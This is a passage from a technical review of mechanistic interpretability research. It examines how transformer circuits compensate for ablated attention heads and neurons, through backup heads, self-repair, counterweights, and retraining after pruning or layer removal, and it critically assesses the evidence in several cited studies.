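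The only way to detect this kind of recovery is to compare the time it takes with the time needed to form the circuit in a network that has learnt everything else and has the same heads disabled. A network with all its heads would be an unfair comparison, because extra heads sped up learning in Singh and colleagues' network even though the task didn't require them.

The network may also learn a different method that gives the same outputs. Dong ran into this with a task that was meant to require $K$ parts. Tokens stood for numbers, and at some positions the right token was the sum of the previous $K$ tokens, with totals wrapping round at 64. For $K = 3$, two consecutive positions that follow the rule give

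$$s_t = s_{t-1} + s_{t-2} + s_{t-3}, \qquad s_{t-1} = s_{t-2} + s_{t-3} + s_{t-4}$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-4}$$

A network can thus get the right answer from two earlier tokens instead of three, and this shortcut needs only two tokens however large $K$ is. To see which method the networks used, Dong tested them at positions where the preceding token did not follow the rule, so that the shortcut gave a wrong answer. Networks trained with $K = 2$ kept 94% of their accuracy there, but networks trained with $K = 3$ kept only 11%. Dong withdrew an earlier estimate of $\beta$, 1.75, because it came from comparing the time to learn the true sum with the time to learn the shortcut.

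To detect a similar detour in an ablated network, the researcher needs inputs on which the old and new methods give different answers. A change of location alone doesn't establish a change of method. Bayat Makou and colleagues also studied a case where two methods did differ, training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In the six models where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the search found circuits that differed in both function and structure. Testing whether a circuit still works in the other condition can therefore distinguish a moved computation from a new one.

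### One circuit with both properties

The compositional and redundancy accounts are compatible if they apply to different stages of the same circuit. The following example is reasoning from the two models, not an experimental result. Suppose that a network has one previous-token head, $P$, and four interchangeable induction heads that all depend on it:

$$\text{copying} = P \text{ AND } (I_1 \text{ OR } I_2 \text{ OR } I_3 \text{ OR } I_4)$$

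The number of heads removed is then a poor guide to the number of missing parts, as the table shows for $\beta = 2.4$.

| Heads removed | Immediate loss | Missing parts ($m$) | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One induction head | Small | 0 | None needed |
| All four induction heads | Total | 1 | 11 |
| The previous-token head | Total | 1 | 11 |
| The previous-token head and three induction heads | Total | 1 | 11 |
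| The previous-token head and all four induction heads | Total | 2 | 122 |

In the same network, removing only $I_1$ would give strong support for redundancy, while removing only $P$ would give strong support for composition. Removing $P$ also leaves four induction heads with nothing to match. If retraining repurposes these heads before a new previous-token head forms, the network goes from missing one part to missing two.

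Real networks may have redundant heads at both stages. Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads in their network, and each was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. Removing one previous-token head from such a network would not destroy copying, whereas it does in the example.

### Predictions for an ablation experiment

The predictions below apply to permanent ablation. For a mixed circuit, the compositional and redundancy columns apply to each stage separately. "From scratch" refers to the comparison network described above, which has the same heads disabled and lacks only the circuit.

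The last row requires finding the backups first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that, in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can be identical to an irrelevant head in its activation, its single-ablation effect and its local influence on the output. The search also has to start from the right heads. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads, with similar damage, the paper's method ranked the known IOI backups no better than chance. A fast recovery after removing all known backups could therefore still come from one the search missed.

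| | Compositional account | Redundancy account | Fresh learning | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate loss** | Large for any necessary part | Small until the last copy goes | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
| **Speed against training from scratch** | Faster by about $e^{\beta(K-m)}$, if free heads and data are equal | Much faster while a copy survives; after that, the time needed to build one | The same | Depends on how hard the new method is to learn |
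| **Effect of removing more parts** | Each further missing part multiplies the time by $e^\beta$ | Little change until the last copy goes, then a jump | Little change while enough heads remain | Little change unless the new method uses those parts |
| **Where the replacement appears** | In a head that did not do the job before and can connect to the surviving parts | In heads that already did the job, or gained importance right after the ablation | In any suitable heads, which may differ between runs | No head takes on the old role |
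| **Effect of ablating known backups first** | Little | Larger immediate loss and slower retraining | Little | Little, unless the new method uses them |

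## Evidence from ablation without retraining

Ablation alone can test several of these predictions. It also comes first because self-repair happens before any weights change, and only recovery after that can be attributed to retraining.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the first clear case of compensation without retraining, in the backup name-mover heads of the IOI circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured how much these heads contribute. Removing the three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups already contributed a little in the intact model, and their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the removal.

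McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in whole attention layers of a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts required the model to recall a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the predicted token, and its ablation effect, which is how far that logit falls when output from another prompt replaces the layer's own. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

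McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an attention layer could lower the predicted token's logit by less than the layer had directly contributed, because later layers partly compensated. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks that had been lowering the predicted token's logit also lowered it less. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

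DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so can train a network to compensate for missing parts. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the compensating layer replaces only the ablated layer's contribution to the logit or also the information that later layers would have read from the ablated layer. If it replaces only the contribution to the logit, there is still lost information for retraining to restore, even where the output looks nearly normal.

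### A formula for self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from selected prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They defined the amount of self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and resampling ablation cuts that contribution to about zero. Without compensation the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

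When a helpful head has negative self-repair, later components work worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. The formula gives only the net result, so repair and breakage of equal size would cancel out. It can also miss repair of heads that act mainly through other heads. A previous-token head, for example, has little direct effect on the output because it mainly passes information to an induction head. If another head took over that role, $\Delta\text{logit}$ and $\Delta\text{DE}$ would both be near zero, and the formula would show no repair.

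Rushing and Nanda ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time over a million tokens of its training text, then made similar measurements in other model families. On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, self-repair partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

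### Compensation by rescaling

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP block comes after them. The only thing left to respond is the final normalisation, whose divisor usually falls from $S$ to a smaller value $S'$ when the loss of a head shortens the residual stream. For a head with nothing but the normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

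$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

A small change in scale can hide much of the effect of removing a head. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's contribution is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

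Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where it mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they used resampled values, on 99% with mean values and on all of them with zeros. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They trace another part to small groups of MLP neurons, which vary by prompt. These neurons normally erase some of what an earlier head wrote, so they have less to erase when that head is removed.

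Neither mechanism involves a spare copy of the lost head, so a small loss after ablation only weakly supports the redundancy account until researchers find a component that does the lost head's job.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for such components by measuring how much more each head matters once the main heads are gone. The researcher chooses a primary set $S$, such as the three name-mover heads, and ablates every other head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once in the model without $S$. The head's score is

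$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta_{u|S}$ is the change from ablating $u$ when $S$ is already missing. The function $\mathcal{E}$ computes the variance of a logit change across tokens, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gave it, and averages this variance over prompts. A shift common to all tokens counts as zero because it doesn't change the predictions.

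Subtracting a head's first measured effect from its second separates backups from heads that already mattered. With made-up numbers, a head whose effect rises from 0.60 to 0.62 scores 0.02, while a backup whose effect rises from 0.02 to 0.50 scores 0.48.

If $S$ contains one head, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$ is the effect of removing both heads together minus the sum of their separate effects. This is the same comparison that distinguishes copies from jointly necessary parts. If $S$ contains three heads, the difference is the sum of $u$'s interactions with each head, each pair and all three together. The researcher can measure this total without testing each combination separately.

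The figures in *Conditional Co-Ablation* differ between versions. Those given here, including the ranking score of 0.941 mentioned earlier, come from the text as it stood on 23 September 2026. Only eight of the 141 candidate heads were known backups, and more non-backups were mixed in near the top of the ranking than one might expect from that score. Average precision, which is 1 only if all the true backups come first, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best method that used only the intact model. Much of the improvement comes from comparing the intact and damaged models, whatever the exact measure of importance. A gradient-based measure compared in this way reached a ranking score of 0.938.

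Rescaling doesn't explain the result. When the researchers held the normalisation factors at their intact values, the ranking score rose to 0.983, and the known backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

The researchers also tested whether these heads' response preserves the behaviour. After removing the name-mover heads, they fixed the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could still make their usual contribution but couldn't increase it. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Fixing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the result for random heads varied widely.

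However, these eight highest-scoring heads are not the same as the known backups. Removing them along with the name-mover heads gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of removing the known backups. For a random set of eight heads, the gap was not much larger, at 1.24. But the highest-scoring heads matched the known backups' effect on the full output distribution more closely than the random set did.

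The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. The researchers ran 12 tests on four kinds of head, including induction and duplicate-token heads, and compared each head's score with the loss from fixing that head at its intact output. The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the induction heads chosen by the method to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads. But it worked better than adding each model's next strongest induction heads in only five of the eight, so ranking heads by ordinary induction scores may be nearly as useful for choosing which extra heads to remove before retraining an induction circuit.

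### Repair or released opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation does not trigger any repair. In their account, the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the ablated signal, usually by counteracting it. They call such a component a counterweight. When ablation weakens the signal, the counterweight counteracts it less, which looks like compensation.

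A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a spare that switches on, because it gives only two measurements, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed attribute. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They set the values of these neurons with a dose $\lambda$, where 1 gives the normal value, $-1$ gives the value from the paired statement, and 0 gives the midpoint.

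A spare that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal is weak enough, then rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is the later unit's contribution to the correct answer, "own" is its contribution at dose 0, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A negative $\gamma$ makes the unit a counterweight. For example, with own = 0.5 and $\gamma = -1.5$, the unit contributes $-1.0$ in the intact model and $+0.5$ when the signal is neutral. A researcher who saw only those two values might conclude that the ablation had recruited the unit.

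Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the response is smooth but doesn't rule out smooth curves other than a straight line. They also chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so we can't infer from this sample how common counterweights are among units in general.

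The dose idea could plausibly explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on one statement and 3 on its partner. The neutral value is 4, and each step of 1 in the dose moves the neuron by 1. Zeroing the neuron therefore gives a dose of $-4$, far beyond the partner's dose of $-1$. If the partner's value were 1 instead, the neutral value would be 3 and each step would move the neuron by 2, so zeroing would give a dose of only $-1.5$. The same ablation therefore disturbs different prompts by very different amounts. Nobody has shown that this explains the noise on ordinary text, since Ahmad and colleagues studied answers at a single token.

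Their account fits parts of the earlier studies well. The late MLP blocks in the Hydra experiments and the erasing neurons in Rushing and Nanda's work both counteracted an earlier component, and did so less after it was removed. The estimates for normalisation differ, with Ahmad and colleagues attributing at most 4.5% of the response to it. But they swapped in values from matched statements, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting a head usually does, so the two estimates don't conflict.

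The backup name-mover heads are the harder case. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the dose could reach followed the straight-line law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of an existing coupling. The evidence against a switch is that the heads responded linearly. The negative slopes don't add to it, because any backup head contributes more as the name-movers' signal weakens. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also supports the case against a switch, since the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and contributed more with each name-mover head removed.

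So the backups were probably never dormant, but they can still do the lost job, because they raise the correct name's logit and the behaviour gets worse when their response is blocked. That is enough to support the redundancy account. A unit whose contribution rises from $-2$ to zero supports it much less, because that unit has only stopped opposing the answer. The value of "own" distinguishes the two cases. At dose 0 the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false, so a unit that still favours the correct answer on both kinds of statement must get the information by another route. Retraining could strengthen that route immediately.

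### Redundant parts that don't respond at all

A single ablation may also do little damage when no other component reacts to it. Suppose two components each contribute $-1$ to a decision, and any negative total means "no". Removing one changes the total from $-2$ to $-1$, so the decision is still "no". If its output is instead replaced with its output on a matched input where the answer is "yes", say $+2$, the total becomes $+1$ and the decision flips. Removal can therefore make a component look dispensable even though replacing its output changes the answer, with no repair in either case. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that this can hold for every component that carries a decision, so that each replacement flips the answer but no single removal does.

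Detecting such redundancy requires removing the components together. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026, not the lead author of the IOI study) did this for copying in six models. Wang used only the weights to estimate which heads can pass information to which, grouped the heads into communities, and chose the community where the induction heads were concentrated. The test sequence was 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Wang mean-ablated the chosen community and measured how much this reduced the gain from copying, defined as the drop in prediction loss from the first 128 tokens to the repeat.

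| Model | Five strongest induction heads | Rest of the community | Whole community | Random heads, same number as the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

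Removing the five heads that attend most strongly to the right token never eliminated copying, and it had little effect in GPT-2 medium and large. Wang treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat; it is unreliable because random ablations also did severe damage in that model. Without GPT-Neo, the range is 3.6% to 60.8%. Model size can't fully explain the differences, since the five heads mattered far more in Pythia-2.8B than in the smaller GPT-2 medium.

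These figures show spare capacity, but they don't show that other heads responded to the loss. Only five of the 720 heads in GPT-2 large were removed, and others may have been copying in parallel all along. Wang also ranked the heads by attention, which is only half of the definition of an induction head. In some models the community is too large to pinpoint the spare capacity. It has 443 heads in Pythia-2.8B and 184 in GPT-2 large, where removing all of them also badly hurt performance on ordinary text.

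GPT-2 small gives more detail because its community has only 30 heads. Removing its previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the 24 heads other than that head and the five induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the two separate losses. The previous-token head therefore seems to have substitutes among the other 24, although Wang didn't identify them. Under the copies model, retraining GPT-2 small without its previous-token head would reveal little about rebuilding, because almost nothing would need rebuilding.

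### A circuit without a compact backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched for a backup and didn't find one. They studied whether a model predicts a living agent or an inanimate cause as the next word. For example, a word like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a word like "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". They tested GPT-2 small and three newer open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

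In each model, they ranked the connections between components and kept the smallest set that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. They then deleted that set and ran the search again on what was left. The best circuit in the remaining network restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best remaining circuit restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

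The 20 connections were also unusually important. Ablating them left at most 5.6% of the difference. Punzo and colleagues tried other groups of 20 from the next 180 connections, and the most damaging group left 58%. The compositional account predicts this pattern for necessary parts. Unlike a search of the intact network, the second search could have found a backup that mattered only after the damage.

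The test has two weaknesses as evidence against redundancy. First, one of the most important connections in these circuits carries the input to the first MLP block. If later components all depend on that block, cutting the connection disables them all, no matter how many copies the later layers contain. Similarly, in an induction circuit with one previous-token head and several induction heads, cutting the previous-token head would disable every induction head. Second, Punzo and colleagues note that their search could miss a backup spread over very many connections, or one that appears only with different data or a different measure of success.

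Ablation therefore gives opposite results for copying in GPT-2 and for the animacy task, even though both studies include GPT-2 small. Whether a network has backup components depends on the ability, and probably on the stage of the circuit that the researcher removes.

### What a frozen network leaves open

None of these tests shows whether compensating heads developed specifically as backups. A head that compensates on IOI prompts may have a different function on other text and respond to the missing signal as a side effect. Rushing and Nanda discuss the speculative iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves the current guess about the next token. A later layer would then correct the error left by an ablation as it corrects any other error, without a dedicated backup. Copies of the model saved during the original training could help by showing whether the compensating response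 appeared with the main head, after it, or while the compensating head was learning something else.

The size of the immediate compensation is also a poor guide to what retraining would build. Removing the name-mover heads from GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, which leaves little error for training to correct and little pressure to form new name-mover heads. Removing the backups as well would make the experiment more informative. In the animacy models, the damage is nearly total, but the verb embeddings still separate the two kinds before the first layer. If the researcher leaves a path from those embeddings to later components, retraining might restore the ability quickly even without a backup.

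## Evidence from removing parts of trained language models and retraining

Retraining changes a damaged network's weights, so the network can recover in ways that self-repair doesn't allow. Few researchers have studied how this recovery involves circuits. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to delete an unwanted concept or make a model cheaper to run, and these studies usually measure whether a score recovers without tracing which components restored it.

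### Removing the neurons for place names

In January 2024, Lo and colleagues published an early direct test on three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They trained each model for three epochs (passes through the training data) to label names of people, places and organisations. They then removed the neurons most associated with place names, retrained the model for up to eight epochs, and looked for neurons that had come to represent the concept.

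To choose the neurons, they compared each one's average activation $\bar{a}_i$ on place names with its average on other words:

$$r_i = \left|\,\bar{a}_i(\text{place names}) - \bar{a}_i(\text{other words})\,\right|$$

Lo and colleagues ranked all neurons by this difference and converted the ranks into a saliency score, which is 1 for the top hundred neurons and falls towards 0 at the bottom. Because the score depends only on rank, about half of the neurons always score above 0.5, however much the network has learnt about places. They set the weights of the top half of the neurons to zero.

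The table shows their average F1 scores over three runs. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of real names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, most salient half removed | DistilGPT2, most salient half removed | DistilGPT2, random half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
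| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT reached a recovery fraction of 0.98 after two epochs, but the scores cover every kind of name, not just places. Removing the "place" neurons also ruined the labelling of people and organisations, and removing the "person" neurons in a separate run cut the overall score just as far, from 0.938 to 0.037. The damage therefore came from losing half the network and is little evidence of where DistilBERT stored the concept of a place.

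Two epochs of retraining is also a long time, since the model had learnt the whole task in three. A pretrained DistilBERT that had lost the same neurons but had never learnt to label names might have reached 0.915 just as quickly. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show whether the model repaired its earlier ability or learnt the task afresh.

In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons lowered the score by 0.224, while removing the most salient ones lowered it by only 0.049. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably don't hold a coherent concept. But if the most salient neurons were the ones the model relies on most, removing them should have done more damage than removing random ones. A more likely explanation is that saliency is correlational. A neuron can respond differently to place names even if later layers don't use that difference to choose a label.

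DistilGPT2 also scored higher after retraining than it had when intact, in both versions of the experiment. It evidently still had room to improve after its first three epochs of training, and retraining gave it up to eight more. Lo and colleagues didn't train an undamaged copy for the same time, so ordinary further learning could account for much of this model's recovery.

### Did the concept move to earlier layers?

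Lo and colleagues compare where the salient neurons were before removal and after retraining, and conclude that the concept moved from the later layers to earlier ones. The percentages in each column of their results add up to 100, so they are shares of all the salient neurons in the model.

These shares would change even if the network learnt nothing. Most of the removed neurons came from the later layers, so most of the neurons left to rank are in the earlier ones. In DistilBERT, the embeddings and each of the six layers have the same number of neurons, so each accounts for 14.3% of the total. If 22.1% of the removed half came from layer 6, that layer holds only $2 \times 14.3 - 22.1 = 6.5\%$ of the survivors.

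| DistilBERT layer | Share of salient neurons, intact | Share of surviving neurons (calculated) | Share of salient neurons, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 12.3% | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

Layers 4 to 6 contain 31% of the surviving neurons but 45% of the salient ones after retraining. The concept is therefore still concentrated in the later layers relative to the surviving neurons, and the removal alone is enough to explain the apparent move.

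The DistilGPT2 results may even support the opposite conclusion. For targeted removal, the last layer's reported share of the salient neurons falls from 25.8% in the intact model to 7.8% after retraining. For random removal, it rises from 7.0% to 28.3%. The method of removal can't affect a model that is still intact, so one table probably has its columns swapped.

The percentages suggest that the targeted table is the faulty one. In the random-removal table, the intact model's percentages correspond to whole numbers of neurons out of 2,700 and the retrained model's to whole numbers out of 1,300, which makes sense for a network that has lost half its neurons. In the targeted table, these totals are swapped. If that table is the faulty one, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2% after retraining. The last layer's share also rose in GPT-2.

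### Were the new neurons primed?

Lo and colleagues also suggest that the concept moved to neurons already "primed" for it because they had responded to something similar. To test this, they took the five tokens that best characterised a neuron's activity before removal and the five that best characterised it after retraining. They converted the tokens into word vectors, averaged each set, and treated a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the two averages as a meaningful relationship.

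For example, one DistilBERT neuron's top tokens at first included "1970", "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron had come to respond to words connected with places while still responding to some of its original top tokens.

The measure compares a neuron only with its own earlier behavior, not with the removed concept, so a neuron that barely changed gets a high score whatever it responds to. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5, whether or not they had become salient for places. In the DistilBERT run with person names, the pattern across layers contradicts the priming idea. Layers 5 and 6 had the highest average saliency after retraining, at 0.797 and 0.872, but the lowest average similarity, at 0.107 and 0.043. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link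 between the two.

Even if priming were real, it would support the redundancy account more than the compositional one. Removing the top half of the ranked neurons leaves some that scored only slightly lower than some of those removed. Retraining could restore the labels by strengthening these near-copies.

### Could the removed neurons recover?

The paper doesn't settle whether the removed weights are held at zero during retraining, and so whether the experiment is a permanent ablation or only an initial zeroing. Read literally, the pseudocode in its appendix allows the removed neurons to relearn the concept, because it sets the chosen weights to zero once and then retrains the model with no step that holds them there. It also checks whether each neuron that has picked up the concept belongs to the removed set, which would be pointless if removed neurons could never learn again.

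The main text, however, places the recovered concept in the "remaining neurons", and the layer percentages count only neurons that were not removed. Leaving the removed neurons out of the count doesn't show that they stayed inactive during retraining, so some of the recovered score may have come from them.

Lo and colleagues showed that small models can quickly relearn a labelling task after losing half their neurons. They didn't ablate any of the neurons that gained saliency, so their study doesn't identify a functional replacement.

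### Restarting idle heads in BLOOM

In the single-author preprint *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) studied regrowth by restarting heads that already seemed to do little. Schallon used BLOOM, a family of open language models from 2022 in which 31% to 44% of heads attend mostly to the first token of the text. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schallon classed 242 of 384 heads as healthy.

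Schallon gave the query, key and value matrices of each collapsed head new random values and set its output matrix to zero, so that the head contributed nothing at first. Training then changed only the restarted heads, 108 in the first round and 39 more in the second. Afterward, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy, which the preprint reports as 98.7% "recovery". Most of those heads had been healthy all along, and the net gain was 137 heads out of a possible 142.

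Whether a head counts as "healthy" depends mainly on how it distributes its attention. On average, it must give no more than half its attention to the first token, and its attention must not be too narrowly focused. A head with random queries and keys would usually spread its attention widely, so it might pass this test before it had learnt anything. Schallon doesn't report how many heads passed just after the restart, so it is unclear how much of the recovery was immediate. Schallon also didn't ablate any revived head to see whether the model's predictions had come to depend on it.

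In the preprint, Schallon trained the collapsed heads from their existing weights, without resetting them, and none recovered in 15 epochs. An idle head is therefore not necessarily able to take over a lost function, and retraining a damaged network may recruit far fewer heads than appear idle.

BLOOM uses a scheme called ALiBi, which lowers a head's attention to distant tokens by an amount that varies between heads. According to the preprint's appendix, the heads most affected by the collapse have the mildest distance penalties. This contradicts Schallon's claim, as stated, that steep penalties caused the collapse. The cause is therefore unclear, but this doesn't change what happened after the restart.

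All 108 heads in the first round became healthy by the third epoch, whether the training text was a curated corpus or C4, a collection of ordinary web text. But the choice of text greatly affected the model's predictions, which Schallon measured by perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | 12 varied prompts | 50 texts from C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| Restarted heads, trained on C4 | 29.59 | 29.30 |
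| Restarted heads, trained on the curated corpus (both rounds) | 28.76 | 74.11 |

Both restarted models did worse than the original on the varied prompts, and the only improvement was on text similar to what the model had just trained on. The attention test gave nearly identical results for heads that had learnt very different things.

Schallon then added 18 heads to the restart, 14 of them healthy. Silencing all 126 chosen heads raised perplexity on the training corpus only from 16.99 to 19.25. After 42 training steps, perplexity had fallen to 12.70, well below the original model's level, but it rose above the original model's level again after about an epoch, as the model memorised the small corpus.

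Schallon takes the temporary gain as evidence that pretraining had left even healthy heads with poor attention patterns. However, the restarted model had just been trained on this corpus, while the original model never had. A fairer comparison would train the same heads for 42 steps from their existing weights. The result also comes from one random seed and one set of heads. All 18 heads attended less to the first token after retraining, but nobody checked whether the 14 healthy ones had regained their original functions.

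After training on the curated corpus, 76 of roughly 200 frozen heads had changed their attention to the first token by more than 0.05. Their weights were fixed, so the change must have come from their inputs. In a search for replacements, a new attention pattern after retraining is therefore not enough to show that a head has learnt something.

### Recovery training after pruning

Compression researchers routinely prune and retrain models, and have done so at much larger scales, but they try to remove the parts that matter least. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026), for example, uses gradients to estimate the importance of each attention head and MLP channel before choosing what to prune. Easy recovery after such pruning is weak evidence about what would happen if a model lost a necessary part.

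Sometimes recovery needs hardly any learning. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, set half the individual weights in every matrix of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, to zero. All the heads remained, but their outputs had degraded. The researchers ran the intact and pruned models on the same inputs, recorded how each head's output differed, and broke these differences down into separate directions $v_i$. For the heads they judged most important, they then corrected the pruned output $z$:

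$$\tilde{z} = z + \sum_i \beta_i v_i + b$$

Training sets the amounts $\beta_i$ and an extra vector $b$ but leaves the directions fixed. The whole correction is the same for every input.

Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 59.99% in the intact model, 54.09% after pruning and 58.83% with the correction, a recovery fraction of 0.80. LoRA, the usual low-compute fine-tuning method, trains small add-on matrices and reached 56.27%, a recovery fraction of 0.37. When Feng and colleagues trained the correction on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the vectors for several heads favoured the tokens "yes" and "no".

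The correction could help later components use what the pruned heads still provide, but it carries no information about the current question. It also comes from measurements of the intact model, so the researchers restored part of the lost signal themselves. Someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had rebuilt 80% of what it lost.

*SHIFT-LLM* (2026) makes a similar point about whole layers. Removing a layer changes the inputs to later layers, and the method corrects for this shift without training. Some of the damage is therefore a mismatch between the remaining layers. Retraining could probably repair this mismatch quickly, much like the missing offset after zero ablation.

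### What returns after whole layers are removed

Layer removal also causes damage that is much harder to repair. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from open models released in 2024 and fine-tuned them on answers written by the intact versions. Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out the answer.

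The gap remained when the researchers made recovery easier by retraining all the weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and testing the models on other problems from the same set. Llama's score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning and rose to 51.5% at best after retraining, a recovery fraction of 0.65. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 89.4% to 2.1% and back to 65.2%, a recovery fraction of 0.72. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact.

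Part of the problem was basic arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues asked models for the single-digit answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Average accuracy across three model families fell to 29% after pruning, and fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. They also tested Minitron, a published model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retraining on about 94 billion tokens. It still hadn't regained the ability to do simple arithmetic. They treat this result as only suggestive, because Minitron's makers chose the layers and training data differently and reported better results after further training on maths and code.

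The slow return of arithmetic is consistent with the compositional account, since a circuit with many missing parts should take longest to rebuild. It could also be due to lost depth, because removing layers reduces the number of steps a network can carry out in sequence. If arithmetic needs more layers than the shortened model has left, some of the missing parts would have nowhere to form. Removing the same number of heads while keeping every layer would help separate the two explanations.

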